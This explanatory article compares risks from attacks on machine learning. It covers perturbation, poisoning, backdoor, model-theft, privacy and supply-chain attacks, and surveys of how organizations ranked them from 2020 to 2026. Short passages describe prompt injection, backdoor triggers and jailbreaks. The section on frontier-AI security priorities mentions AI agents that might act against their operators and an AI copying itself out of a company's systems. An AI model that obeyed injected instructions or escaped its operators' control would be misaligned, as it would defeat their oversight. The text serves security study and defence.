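# Why Organizations Ranked Model Theft, Privacy and Supply Chain Risks Above Perturbation Attacks on Machine Learning

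## The attacks and how their risk is compared

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine learning systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Much of the work concerns perturbation attacks, in which the attacker computes a very small change to an input. When researchers began to survey companies and public bodies in 2020, these organizations mostly ranked perturbation attacks low and worried more about other threats, such as poisoned data and stolen models. Judging whether they were right requires knowing what each attack involves and what it means to rank one threat above another.

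### The perturbation attack

Many of these attacks target a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. A classifier learns how to sort from examples that its developers have labelled with the correct categories. A training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the loss is low on those examples. The loss measures how wrong the program's answers are. The developers then use the classifier on inputs it has never processed before.

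In a perturbation attack, the attacker starts from an input that the classifier handles correctly and looks for a small change that makes it err. The usual formula is:

maximize L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here x is the input, y its correct label, f the classifier, L the loss and d the change. The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change and must not exceed the budget e, so researchers call these attacks norm-bounded. The most common choice is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single feature of the input. A budget of 0.01 then lets the attacker alter every pixel of an image by up to 0.01. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in nearly every paper they surveyed on defences against perturbations. The formula has changed little since, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*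 (2026) uses the same set-up, with the maximum norm as the typical choice.

To find a damaging d, the attacker usually computes a gradient, the set of derivatives that show how the loss would respond to a small change in each feature of the input. Training algorithms do the same for the model's weights. An attack that uses the gradient is called a gradient-based attack. The simplest version, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), uses only the sign of each derivative and changes every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent is a stronger method. It takes many small steps of this kind and, whenever a step exceeds the budget, brings the change back to the limit. It also takes more computing time, since a strong attack may need to allow thousands of steps, according to *Stop Walking in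 Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested projected gradient descent by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs for each image ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. The formula appeals to researchers partly because it sets a precise problem that a standard method seems to solve well.

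A linear classifier shows why tiny changes to an input can matter. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products; a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Suppose there are 1,000 features, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an input scores 0.5. An attacker lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each feature that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.001, so together they lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier switches its answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

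Goodfellow and colleagues give a general rule that the score moves by the budget times the average size of a weight times the number of features, so smaller changes suffice when there are more features. With 100,000 features, fewer than many colour photographs have, a change of 0.0001 to each would do the same damage. They tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from white to black, a change that leaves the digits legible to people.

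Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep neural networks, which stack many layers of such sums with bends in between, were vulnerable for the same reason, because in practice they behave too much like linear models. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on this explanation. They showed that the networks bend more between an image and its attacked version than in a random direction, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. The attack still works on deep networks, but the arithmetic above is exact only for linear models and gives just a rough intuition for the rest.

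### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The formula specifies that the attacker wants to cause an error and may change the input within a budget, but it doesn't specify how much the attacker knows.

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient directly, and researchers call this full access white-box. With black-box access, an attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker can still carry out some attacks by estimating the gradient from how the outputs change between similar inputs, or by building a substitute model, attacking it, and trying the result on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Such numbers call for some caution, because experiments in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*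 showed that these attacks worked less well against commercial cloud services than research papers had reported, partly because of common mistakes in how researchers measured them.

Some systems give outsiders neither kind of access. One example is network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in a company's traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker has no gradients to work with and that operators do not design the detectors for outsiders to query. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box research because it tests a system against the worst possible attacker, even if such an attacker is unlikely.

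Perturbation attacks are also only one narrow kind of evasion, which covers any change to an input at the time of use that makes a model err. Most of the examples in Gilmer and colleagues do not limit the attacker to small changes. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a copyright filter, and viewers will notice but not mind. A spammer can hide an advertisement in an image drawn from scratch, with no original to perturb. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The norms used to measure perturbations also poorly reflect what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change in all the usual norms.

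Chatbots have introduced another attack, prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. The attacker can write this text by hand, without computing gradients or keeping to a perturbation budget.

The word "evasion" needs care in surveys. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, defined it as a careful change that the attacker makes to the input, based on the classifier. This definition is much closer to a perturbation attack than to the cropped boxing match.

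### The other attacks, by the harm they do

Evasion causes wrong outputs, and an attacker can also cause them earlier through poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the resulting model performs worse or misbehaves. For example, a spammer can send junk messages full of words from ordinary correspondence. If the filter's owner then trains on them as examples of spam, the filter starts to block legitimate mail. A filter that blocks enough legitimate mail becomes useless, which security specialists call a loss of availability.

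A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A face recognition system might work normally until somebody puts on a particular pair of earrings, and then identify the wearer as the chief executive. Researchers have used earrings and sunglasses as triggers. The attacker usually has to plant the trigger in the training data and later show it to the finished model. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the test data do not contain the trigger.

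Other attacks expose the owner's secrets. Model theft means obtaining a copy of a model without permission, through either model extraction or weight theft. In model extraction, which several studies call model stealing, the attacker queries the model and uses the answers to copy its behaviour or parameters. A shop might send thousands of product descriptions to a rival's pricing service and train its own model on the prices it returns. (Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, which developers also do with permission, for example to make a cheaper version of their own product.) In weight theft, which is simpler, the attacker takes the files that hold the parameters. An employee might copy them to a memory stick before leaving for a competitor.

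Attacks can also reveal secrets about the people in the training data. Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in that data. Models tend to do better on their training examples than on new ones, so an unusually good answer suggests that the record was included. If all the records came from patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was among them also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Model inversion means reconstructing features of the training data from the answers. An attacker could adjust a blank image step by step until a face recognition system reports a near-certain match with a named person. The result would be a likeness of that person, not one of the original photographs. Vassilev and colleagues classify extraction as a privacy attack along with these two, so "privacy" in their taxonomy covers a company's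 trade secrets as well as a patient's diagnosis.

The remaining attacks can make an organization lose control of the whole system. A supply chain attack comes through the outside data, models, software packages and services that developers use to build a machine learning system. A programmer who downloads a free model may also download code that gives its author access to the company's computers. Ordinary intrusion is a conventional security breach that needs no attack on a model's learning. For example, a clerk types a password into a fake login page, and the intruder can then open whatever the clerk could. Vassilev and colleagues leave such breaches to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but the people who defend these systems have to deal with both conventional breaches and attacks on a model's learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar,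 Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a set of interviews by Microsoft staff, one security analyst said the top threat was malware and spearphishing, which is phishing aimed at a chosen person.

These categories overlap, which affects any ranking of them. "Supply chain" and "ordinary intrusion" describe how an attacker gets in, while "backdoor" and "weight theft" describe what the attacker does afterward, so a single incident can fall under both kinds of label. Siva Kumar and colleagues gave interviewees backdoors and supply chain attacks as separate choices but cited the same paper as the example of each, so someone afraid of downloading a tampered model could have picked either. One attack can also make another easier, since a thief who has extracted a good copy of a model can compute gradients on the copy and use them to attack the original.

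### Likelihood and impact

The risk of an attack depends on how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Multiplying the two gives an average yearly cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rare attack would cost a company $10 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, while a common attack would cost $1 million and has a 5% chance. The rare attack costs $10,000 a year on average, and the common one costs $50,000. The company's head of security could name the rare attack when a researcher asks which would hurt most, and the common one when asked which is most probable, without contradiction.

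On these figures, defending against the common attack also deserves more of the budget. A defence that halves its probability is worth 25,000 dollars a year, while even a perfect defence against the rare attack is worth only 10,000. But if the chance of the rare attack were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the two attacks would have the same expected cost, and hardly anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.5% for an attack that few people have observed. A company that could not survive a loss of 10 million may also sensibly pay more than the average loss of 10,000 a year to avoid it, just as people buy fire insurance at more than its average payout.

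Siva Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organizations, "Which attack would affect your org the most?" This question is about impact, although some respondents may well have considered likelihood too. Each organization could choose only one of eleven attacks, so an attack that every organization considered its second-greatest worry would have received no votes.

Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to fall victim to an attack of any kind on their AI systems in the next 12 months. For individual attacks, participants instead rated "relevance", which mixes likelihood and impact. Those who called an attack relevant gave reasons such as business, financial or ethical harm, while those who called it irrelevant often explained that their application or the way they had deployed it made the attack infeasible. A low relevance score can therefore come from someone who thinks the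 attack would be harmless, or from someone who thinks it would be a disaster but could not happen to them.

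## What organizations ranked highest, 2020 to 2026

Two academic studies, published in 2020 and 2022, asked people who work with machine learning which attacks on their systems they feared. Since 2024 most of the evidence has come from commercial surveys of executives, many at firms that buy AI from other companies. The commercial surveys also offered different answer options, so the results do not form a single series, and some apparent changes in what organizations fear come from changes in the questions.

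### The Microsoft interviews

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations, mostly in the United States or Europe. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees. The sample included Fortune 500 companies, non-profits and government bodies, but no start-ups. The interviewers counted 22 organizations in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and finance, and the others included a publisher and a food processor. At each organization, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They chose organizations that had already invested seriously in machine learning, so these organizations had probably thought harder about these attacks than most others had.

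The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked each organization for the one that would affect it most:

| Attack | Picks |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model extraction ("model stealing") | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Perturbation attacks ("adversarial examples") | 2 |
| Perturbation attacks on physical objects | 0 |
| Reprogramming a model to do a task for the attacker | 0 |
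| Recovery of training data by a malicious provider | 0 |
| Attacks on the machine learning supply chain | 0 |
| Exploiting software dependencies | 0 |

The picks add up to 29, although each of the 28 organizations had one pick. The sector breakdown also adds up to 29, with 23 organizations in the security-sensitive fields instead of 22. Perhaps the interviewers counted one organization twice. Removing any one pick would still leave poisoning first.

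The interviews are decent evidence that organizations feared poisoning more than perturbation attacks, but there were too few picks to give more than weak evidence that they feared it more than model extraction. Poisoning received 10 picks and model extraction 6. If organizations feared the two equally, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 45% of the time. For poisoning and perturbation attacks, which received 10 and 2 picks, the chance is about 4%. Both percentages assume a random sample, which this was not.

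The order also depends on how one groups the attacks. Attackers usually plant backdoors through the training data, so one could count backdoors as poisoning, which would then have 14 picks. Model extraction, model inversion and membership inference, which all expose secrets, got 13 picks together. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that organizations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy. This seems to conflict with their table, where the two attacks that reveal information about training data, inversion and membership inference, got seven picks together. Perturbation attacks stay near the bottom however one groups the rows.

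The list also left out phishing, stolen passwords and other ordinary intrusions, so the item ranked first was not necessarily an organization's biggest worry. The interviewers found that organizations still focused on traditional security. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six, all large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning.

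### The survey of 139 practitioners

Grosse and colleagues surveyed a more varied group of individuals. They started with their own contacts, then sent direct messages to members of online communities for machine learning practitioners. The 139 participants worked at organizations in at least 26 countries, and 22% were at organizations with fewer than 50 employees. About two thirds were machine learning engineers, machine learning researchers or data scientists, and about 35 participants were academics without industry experience.

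The questionnaire opened by asking for the most pressing security challenges in the participant's AI systems, before it named any attack. The researchers sorted the free-text answers into topics, and one answer could count under several:

| Topic of the answer | Times assigned |
|---|---|
| Data | 52 |
| Security unrelated to machine learning, such as access control | 35 |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 |
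| Security within the organization, such as convincing managers of a risk | 20 |
| Privacy | 16 |
| General machine learning problems, such as explaining a model | 10 |

Attacks on machine learning made up about one in seven of these. Participants named poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model extraction once. The other answers in that category were more general, such as wanting to understand threats specific to AI.

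The large "data" group is hard to interpret. Seventeen answers concerned sensitive data such as health records, but many others were little more than "data security" or "data leak". Grosse and colleagues point out that almost every attack on machine learning could count as an attack through data, and an ordinary database breach could too. Someone who answered "data security" may have meant poisoned training examples or a lost laptop.

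The researchers then described five attacks in two sentences each, without naming them, and asked participants to rate each attack's relevance to their work on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". They added a sixth, invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model, to check whether people would rate any attack highly. The averages include blank answers, so the differences between averages are more informative than the averages themselves.

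| Order shown | Attack | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoning | 2.37 |
| 2 | Evasion | 1.99 |
| 3 | Backdoors | 1.76 |
| 4 | Invented attack | 0.26 |
| 5 | Membership inference | 1.71 |
| 6 | Model extraction | 1.71 |

Poisoning came first again. Evasion came second, well above its place in the Microsoft interviews, but the result is weak evidence. Every participant was asked about the attacks in the same order, and the ratings of the real attacks never rose from one to the next. Grosse and colleagues suspect that participants were getting tired, although they also note that poisoning may be the most feared attack, as in 2020. Evasion's lead over the three real attacks below it is also small enough to be due to chance.

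The other reason is that participants saw a looser description of evasion, "specially crafted inputs that lead to wrong predictions", instead of the paper's narrow definition. The description did not limit the size of the change or require any computation. A participant who worried about spammers rewording their messages could have called this attack very relevant without thinking of perturbation attacks.

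Ratings also varied with the participant's industry. The 15 people at IT security companies rated evasion 2.73 on average, against 1.90 for everyone else, and backdoors 3.00, against 1.60. Grosse and colleagues expected the 18 people in healthcare to worry more about membership inference, since patient records are sensitive. They found no difference, but could easily have missed one in such a small group.

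The survey also asked about experience. Only 17.2% of participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely, and about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said that somebody or something had already circumvented their AI systems, and the researchers asked them to describe the most severe case. Their descriptions sort as follows:

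- Three described evasion. One involved job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anybody had intended the errors.
- Two described poisoning. One was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.
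- Six described data breaches, which the researchers assumed had nothing to do with machine learning.
- Four described other conventional incidents, such as intruders who used the organization's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine left the box empty or wrote too little to classify.

No respondent described an attacker who computed a small change to an input, though the nine unclear replies could include such a case, and others could have gone unnoticed. The clearest report of a deliberate attack on a model's learning involved resentful data labellers, who did not need an algorithm.

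### Surveys of executives since 2024

Later surveys questioned people who ran IT and security departments while their companies were adopting generative AI, systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. For Microsoft's *Accelerate AI transformation with strong security*, a research firm surveyed 402 people who make IT and data security decisions in June 2024. They worked at companies with 1,000 or more employees, mostly in English-speaking countries. Acuvity AI (2025) surveyed 275 executives at companies with at least 500 employees. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) contains the full results and reports that the survey took place in the United States in August and September 2025. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) covers more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries.

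All of these companies sell products that address the problems they ask about. Microsoft's paper advises readers to adopt "a comprehensive security solution for AI", Acuvity sold a platform for controlling how companies use AI, and Darktrace ends its results by inviting readers to secure AI with its product. These sponsors gain if worry looks widespread, which is a reason to discount the overall level of concern they report. It's less obvious that they gain from any particular ranking of worries, but they write the list of options, and a vendor has little reason to include a problem its products can't address.

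The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) provides a partial check because the Forum does not sell security products, although its partner on the survey, the consulting firm Accenture, has a cybersecurity business. More than 100 chief executives named the one security issue with generative AI that concerned them most. Respondents to the Microsoft and Darktrace surveys could choose several, so those percentages are higher.

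| Respondents | Data leaks or exposure | Attacks on the model | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, firms using generative AI | 63% | no such option listed | 39% (risky or insecure plugins) |
| Microsoft, firms developing it | 60% | poisoning 23%, adversarial prompts 22%, model theft 20% | 27% |
| Darktrace, IT security leaders | 61% | 34% (poisoning and adversarial attacks combined) | 23% |
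| World Economic Forum, chief executives | 30% | 15% (technical security of AI systems) | 6% |

None of these surveys has a figure for perturbation attacks alone. Darktrace combines them with poisoning under "model integrity risks", a category that ranks above the supply chain, 34% to 23%. Microsoft's option about adversarial prompts concerns instructions to language models. The direct evidence that organizations ranked perturbation attacks low therefore comes from the 2020 Microsoft interviews, with some support from the three unprompted mentions of evasion in the practitioner survey. The later surveys show which risks ranked highest but are nearly useless for judging how low perturbation attacks now rank.

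### Worry about data

Data exposure leads every row of that table, and it also ranked first in two Cloud Security Alliance surveys. In *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), which Google commissioned, 52% of respondents cited data exposure as their top concern, followed by regulatory compliance (16%), compromise of the model's integrity (12%) and data poisoning (10%). In a survey of financial firms, announced through Business Wire in June 2026, leakage of sensitive data through AI interactions ranked first at 61%, far ahead of attacks on models.

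Acuvity asked about likelihood, and got a similar answer. Half of its respondents expected generative AI tools to leak data in the next 12 months, and 49% expected an incident involving shadow AI, which means AI tools that employees use without approval. (The published question allows only one choice, but the shares add up to about 300%, so respondents must have picked around three each.)

Organizations worried about data throughout the period, but not always about the same thing. Those that picked poisoning in 2020 feared that somebody would tamper with the data going into a model. The executives of 2024 to 2026 mostly fear that data will get out. This often happens without an attacker, as when an employee pastes a client's contract into a chatbot and the company loses control of the text. Proofpoint notes that such leaks often come from legitimate use. Siva Kumar and colleagues studied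 only failures caused by malicious attackers, so organizations in 2020 could not report a fear of their own careless employees.

When practitioners in the 2022 study answered without prompting, data came first, and many of the specific answers were about leaks and sensitive records. This suggests that the fear of losing data predates the chatbot surveys and that the interviewers' list of eleven attacks hid some of it.

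Concern about privacy has varied a good deal from year to year. In the *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) from Lakera, an AI security vendor, the share of respondents who named privacy as their top concern fell from 73% to 46% in a year, as attention shifted to attackers and AI agents. The World Economic Forum found the opposite shift a year later. Among all its respondents, concern about data leaks from generative AI rose from 22% in 2025 to 34% in 2026, while concern about attackers becoming more capable fell from 47% to 29%. Lakera and the World Economic Forum asked different people in different years, so both shifts could be real. They could also come largely from who happened to answer, and swings this large are a reason not to rely on any one year's percentage.

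### The rise of the supply chain

No organization picked the supply chain in 2020, although two of the eleven options covered it. In the later practitioner survey, at least one participant mentioned it unprompted, citing a flaw in Log4J, a free software component that many companies had built into their systems. In Microsoft's 2024 survey, 27% of the firms developing generative AI chose supply chain vulnerability, and 32% chose malicious models. In Acuvity's later survey, 31% of respondents said the AI supply chain would need more new investment than any other area of AI security, making it the most common answer.

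A company that worries most about data leaks may still plan to spend new money elsewhere because it already owns tools against them. Acuvity also used a very broad definition, which included models, datasets, AI agents, plugins, connections to outside services and the AI features in purchased software. For a company that buys its AI, this covers nearly all the AI it has.

In a follow-up question about which part of the AI supply chain posed the greatest risk, 31% of respondents chose data sources and embeddings (numerical versions of documents that let a model search them). Another 29% chose outside services and the AI features in purchased software. Only 13% chose the origin of models, the part closest to the tampered model that Siva Kumar and colleagues had in mind. Much of the new concern about the supply chain looks like concern about data and outside providers under a broader heading.

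None of the 28 organizations interviewed in 2020 put the supply chain first. If the true share had been 31%, as it was among Acuvity's respondents, a random sample of 28 would almost never have produced that result. If it had been 6%, as it was among the World Economic Forum's chief executives in 2026, the sample would have produced it about 18% of the time. The interviews are therefore consistent with a large rise since 2020 when compared with Acuvity's survey, and with no rise when compared with the chief executives.

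Supply chain risk ranked lower in other surveys. It came seventh of eight concerns in the Darktrace survey. Security chiefs told the World Economic Forum that supply chain disruption was their second-greatest cyber risk, after ransomware, in both 2025 and 2026. That question covered any supplier, whether or not AI was involved. Chief executives ranked supply chain disruption third in 2025 and left it out of their top three in 2026. Organizations now commonly name supply chain risk as a concern, but the claim that it is their top concern rests on one vendor's question about budgets.

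### Builders and buyers

Some of the difference between 2020 and the later surveys comes from who answered. Of the 28 organizations in the Microsoft interviews, 16 built models with standard software toolkits, two built them from scratch, and ten rented machine learning as a service. A company that trains its own model has training data that somebody could poison and a model worth copying. A company that pays for a chatbot has neither, but its employees type confidential information into it. The first kind of company would probably mention poisoning, and the second leaks. Siva Kumar and colleagues do not break down the picks by how each organization got its models, so readers cannot check this directly in their data.

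Microsoft's 2024 survey comes closer to a test because it has separate results for firms that use generative AI and firms that develop it. Poisoning, model theft and adversarial prompts appear only in the results for developers. Firms that use generative AI worried about inaccurate answers, staff seeing data they were not entitled to, and insecure plugins. However, the two groups seem to have had different lists of risks, with 12 items for users and 15 for developers. If so, Microsoft had assumed in advance that users would not worry about poisoning, and the comparison cannot show whether they did.

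Sixty percent of the developers chose data leaks, compared with 23% for poisoning and 20% for model theft. Developing AI seems to add worries about the model without replacing worries about data. That leaves part of the contrast with 2020 unexplained. The most likely reason for it is that the 2020 list included only technical ways of extracting data from a model, not plain data leaks.

Buyers also seem to know that they depend on others. Darktrace asked how concerned respondents were about AI tools from outside companies and about models built in-house. In the public sector 87% were concerned about the outside tools and 71% about in-house models, and the outside tools also led in finance, healthcare, manufacturing and education. (Darktrace describes these people as "extremely or very concerned", but its figure for outside tools across the whole sample is only 44%, so the sector figures probably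 include moderate concern as well.)

Rankings also depend on respondents' jobs. In Lakera's survey, business leaders worried mainly about privacy, while developers were more concerned with misuse, researchers with new kinds of weakness, and analysts with unauthorized access. The World Economic Forum found a similar split over cyber risk in general in 2026, when chief executives ranked fraud first and security chiefs ranked ransomware first. A survey of executives will tend to put privacy and fraud at the top, and a survey of engineers will tend to put attacks on models there, even if both groups work for the same companies.

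### Priorities for the most advanced models

Companies that develop the most capable models, often called frontier AI, are unusual among builders because a single set of weights may represent billions of dollars of research. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and the research organization RAND produced a ranking for this part of the field. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks projects, such as a new standard or a new kind of hardware, rather than attacks, but the ranking still shows which attacks the experts had in mind.

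The organizers invited 30 experts to initial interviews, of whom five took part, and drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then met at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added more projects and rated the importance of every project from 1 to 5. The organizers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them, so a project scored high mainly by getting several fives.

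A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, with a score of 46.9. Two other projects in the top ten would directly protect weights from theft. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights and data while a computer is working on them, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing and using weights came ninth. Rules for what AI agents may do came third, and a way to prove that an AI system cannot take certain dangerous actions, such as copying itself out of the company's computers, came tenth.

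None of the 18 priorities in the final agenda is about resisting perturbation attacks or specifically about poisoning, the top pick of 2020. Gekker and colleagues call the early work on fooling classifiers foundational, but say it assumed that models were narrow parts of larger systems with limited tasks. The scope of "AI security" has since grown to include guarding weights and containing AI agents that might act against their operators. On this view, perturbation attacks rank lower partly because the field now covers more risks.

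The exact order deserves little weight. Each project had at most 14 raters, so one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its score by at least 6.4 points, and only 11.7 points separate first place from tenth. The experts disagreed more about the deterrence strategy than about most of the other leading projects, and they agreed most about confidential computing. The organizers also recruited the experts largely through their own professional networks.

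Irregular also has a commercial interest, since it sells security testing and audits to AI companies and the agenda recommends testing standards and audit protocols. The paper discloses this interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations. The emphasis on theft is harder to attribute to this interest, because Irregular's disclosed business is testing and auditing, not building secure hardware.

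A second ranking takes cost into account. For each project the organizers divided importance by the effort required, multiplied by one more than the number of existing efforts:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The extra one counts the new project, which would share the credit with everyone already working on the problem. Workshop participants rated importance, seven other experts scored effort, and the organizers counted existing efforts. A public collection of security guidance and tools scored highest, at 2.29, although its importance score was only 8.75. The hardware module for weights scored 0.03 and confidential computing 0.02, despite importance scores of 35.5 and 42.7. By this calculation, two of the main technical defences against weight theft would bring little progress for a given amount of work.

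## Why researchers concentrated on small perturbations

Organizations ranked perturbation attacks near the bottom in 2020, while academic work on attacking machine learning was growing fast. The best-known counts of that work include much more than perturbation attacks, which makes the contrast look larger than it was. Researchers also had reasons to study small perturbations whether or not criminals used them.

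### What the paper counts include

*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021), a talk by a Microsoft security specialist, reported more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. This is good evidence that the field was large, but the total includes papers on poisoning and model theft, so it doesn't show how much of the work dealt with small perturbations.

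A narrower count is hard to find. Carlini (2018), a security researcher, wrote a reading guide, last updated in November 2019, that linked to a list of more than 1,000 papers on "adversarial examples". This is the usual academic name for inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda now continues it with a program that adds new papers resembling the old entries. By September 1, 2026, the program had added 2,806, about eight a day. This isn't a clean count of perturbation papers either, because the recent titles that Waseda University lists include papers on backdoors, poisoned documents, model extraction and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards.

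Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed the 1,549 papers accepted by the four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They classified 88 of them, about 6%, as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. Those 78 could include papers on copying a deep network, because they are grouped by type of model rather than type of attack. The other 94% covered other topics, and these conferences mainly publish work on conventional security, so academic security research as a whole is unlikely to have neglected ordinary break-ins.

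Piao, Li and Woods (2025) come closest to a breakdown by attack in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took a public list of 359 papers on AI security and safety at the same four conferences from 2020 to 2024 and kept 260, excluding, for example, papers that used AI to detect attacks. "Adversarial attacks" and "instruction tuning" together made up more than 64% of the total, and model extraction and inversion made up a quarter. Instruction tuning normally means training a language model on examples of instructions and good answers, but as a category here it appears to cover attacks on chatbots. The 64% combines the two categories, so perturbation attacks could account for most of it or for much less.

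These shares look less lopsided next to the 2020 Microsoft interviews. Model extraction and inversion got about a third of the picks in the interviews, close to their quarter of the papers. Poisoning got another third of the picks, but it shares the remaining 11% or so of the papers with everything else, unless Piao and colleagues counted it under instruction tuning.

Counts of papers at security conferences also leave out machine learning and computer vision conferences, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security by venue and found 629 from AI venues and 279 from security venues. Perturbation papers probably tend to go to AI venues, since many of them concern images. If so, counts at security conferences understate their share.

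The mismatch therefore seems real for perturbation attacks, and probably for poisoning, but much smaller for model theft and privacy than the raw totals suggest. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 industrial practitioners about the six attacks that researchers study most and found that all six could apply to AI as companies use it. However, researchers often assume that attackers have access to information that real attackers seldom get.

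### A problem with checkable answers

According to Carlini, in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, the best-known early work on small perturbations was entirely about generalization, meaning how well a model handles new inputs. Academics did not start studying small perturbations by looking at what criminals do, although a separate line of work from the same years did consider security.

Limiting the size of the change made it easy to check a classifier's answers. Suppose a researcher alters a photograph of a cat and the classifier answers "dog". To know whether that is an error, someone has to know what the altered picture shows. If no pixel has changed by more than a tiny amount, the picture still shows a cat, and a computer can score a million such answers without anyone looking at them. If the researcher may repaint half the picture, a person has to check each one. Gilmer and colleagues,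 including Goodfellow, write that the norm-bounded version in Goodfellow's 2014 paper was intended as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems.

A fixed budget also makes claims about a defence testable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits can defeat any classifier by replacing the picture or tampering with the weights. Once a developer claims a certain accuracy within a budget of 0.01, other researchers can test the claim by looking for changes within that budget that push accuracy below the claimed level, and larger changes don't count.

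Mądry and colleagues turned the attack into a goal for training. They looked for weights w that solve:

minimize over w: the average over examples of [ the maximum of L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's formula from before, applied to one example. The rest is ordinary training, but on the altered examples instead of the original ones. If the bracketed loss is low enough for an input, no permitted change to that input will fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs correctly. They called robustness against precisely defined attackers "an important stepping stone" towards fully resistant models.

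The guarantee depends on the bracketed maximum, which nobody knows how to compute exactly in reasonable time for a large network. Researchers estimate it by running an attack, and a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports successful attacks on seven of nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Those defences had mostly made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the damaging inputs. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that three papers had overturned by mid-2018. One strength of the method is that its precise rules allowed other researchers to catch these errors, although the rules did not prevent them.

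### What a worst-case test can show

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for testing a model against perturbations, and only one involves someone who wants to attack it.

Another reason to study attacks is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, an engineer who tests it on a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost certainly look like one that never fails. An attack algorithm searches for failures directly. If a strong search finds none, that is good evidence that chance won't produce one either. A carmaker could therefore want this test even if nobody had ever tried to fool its cars.

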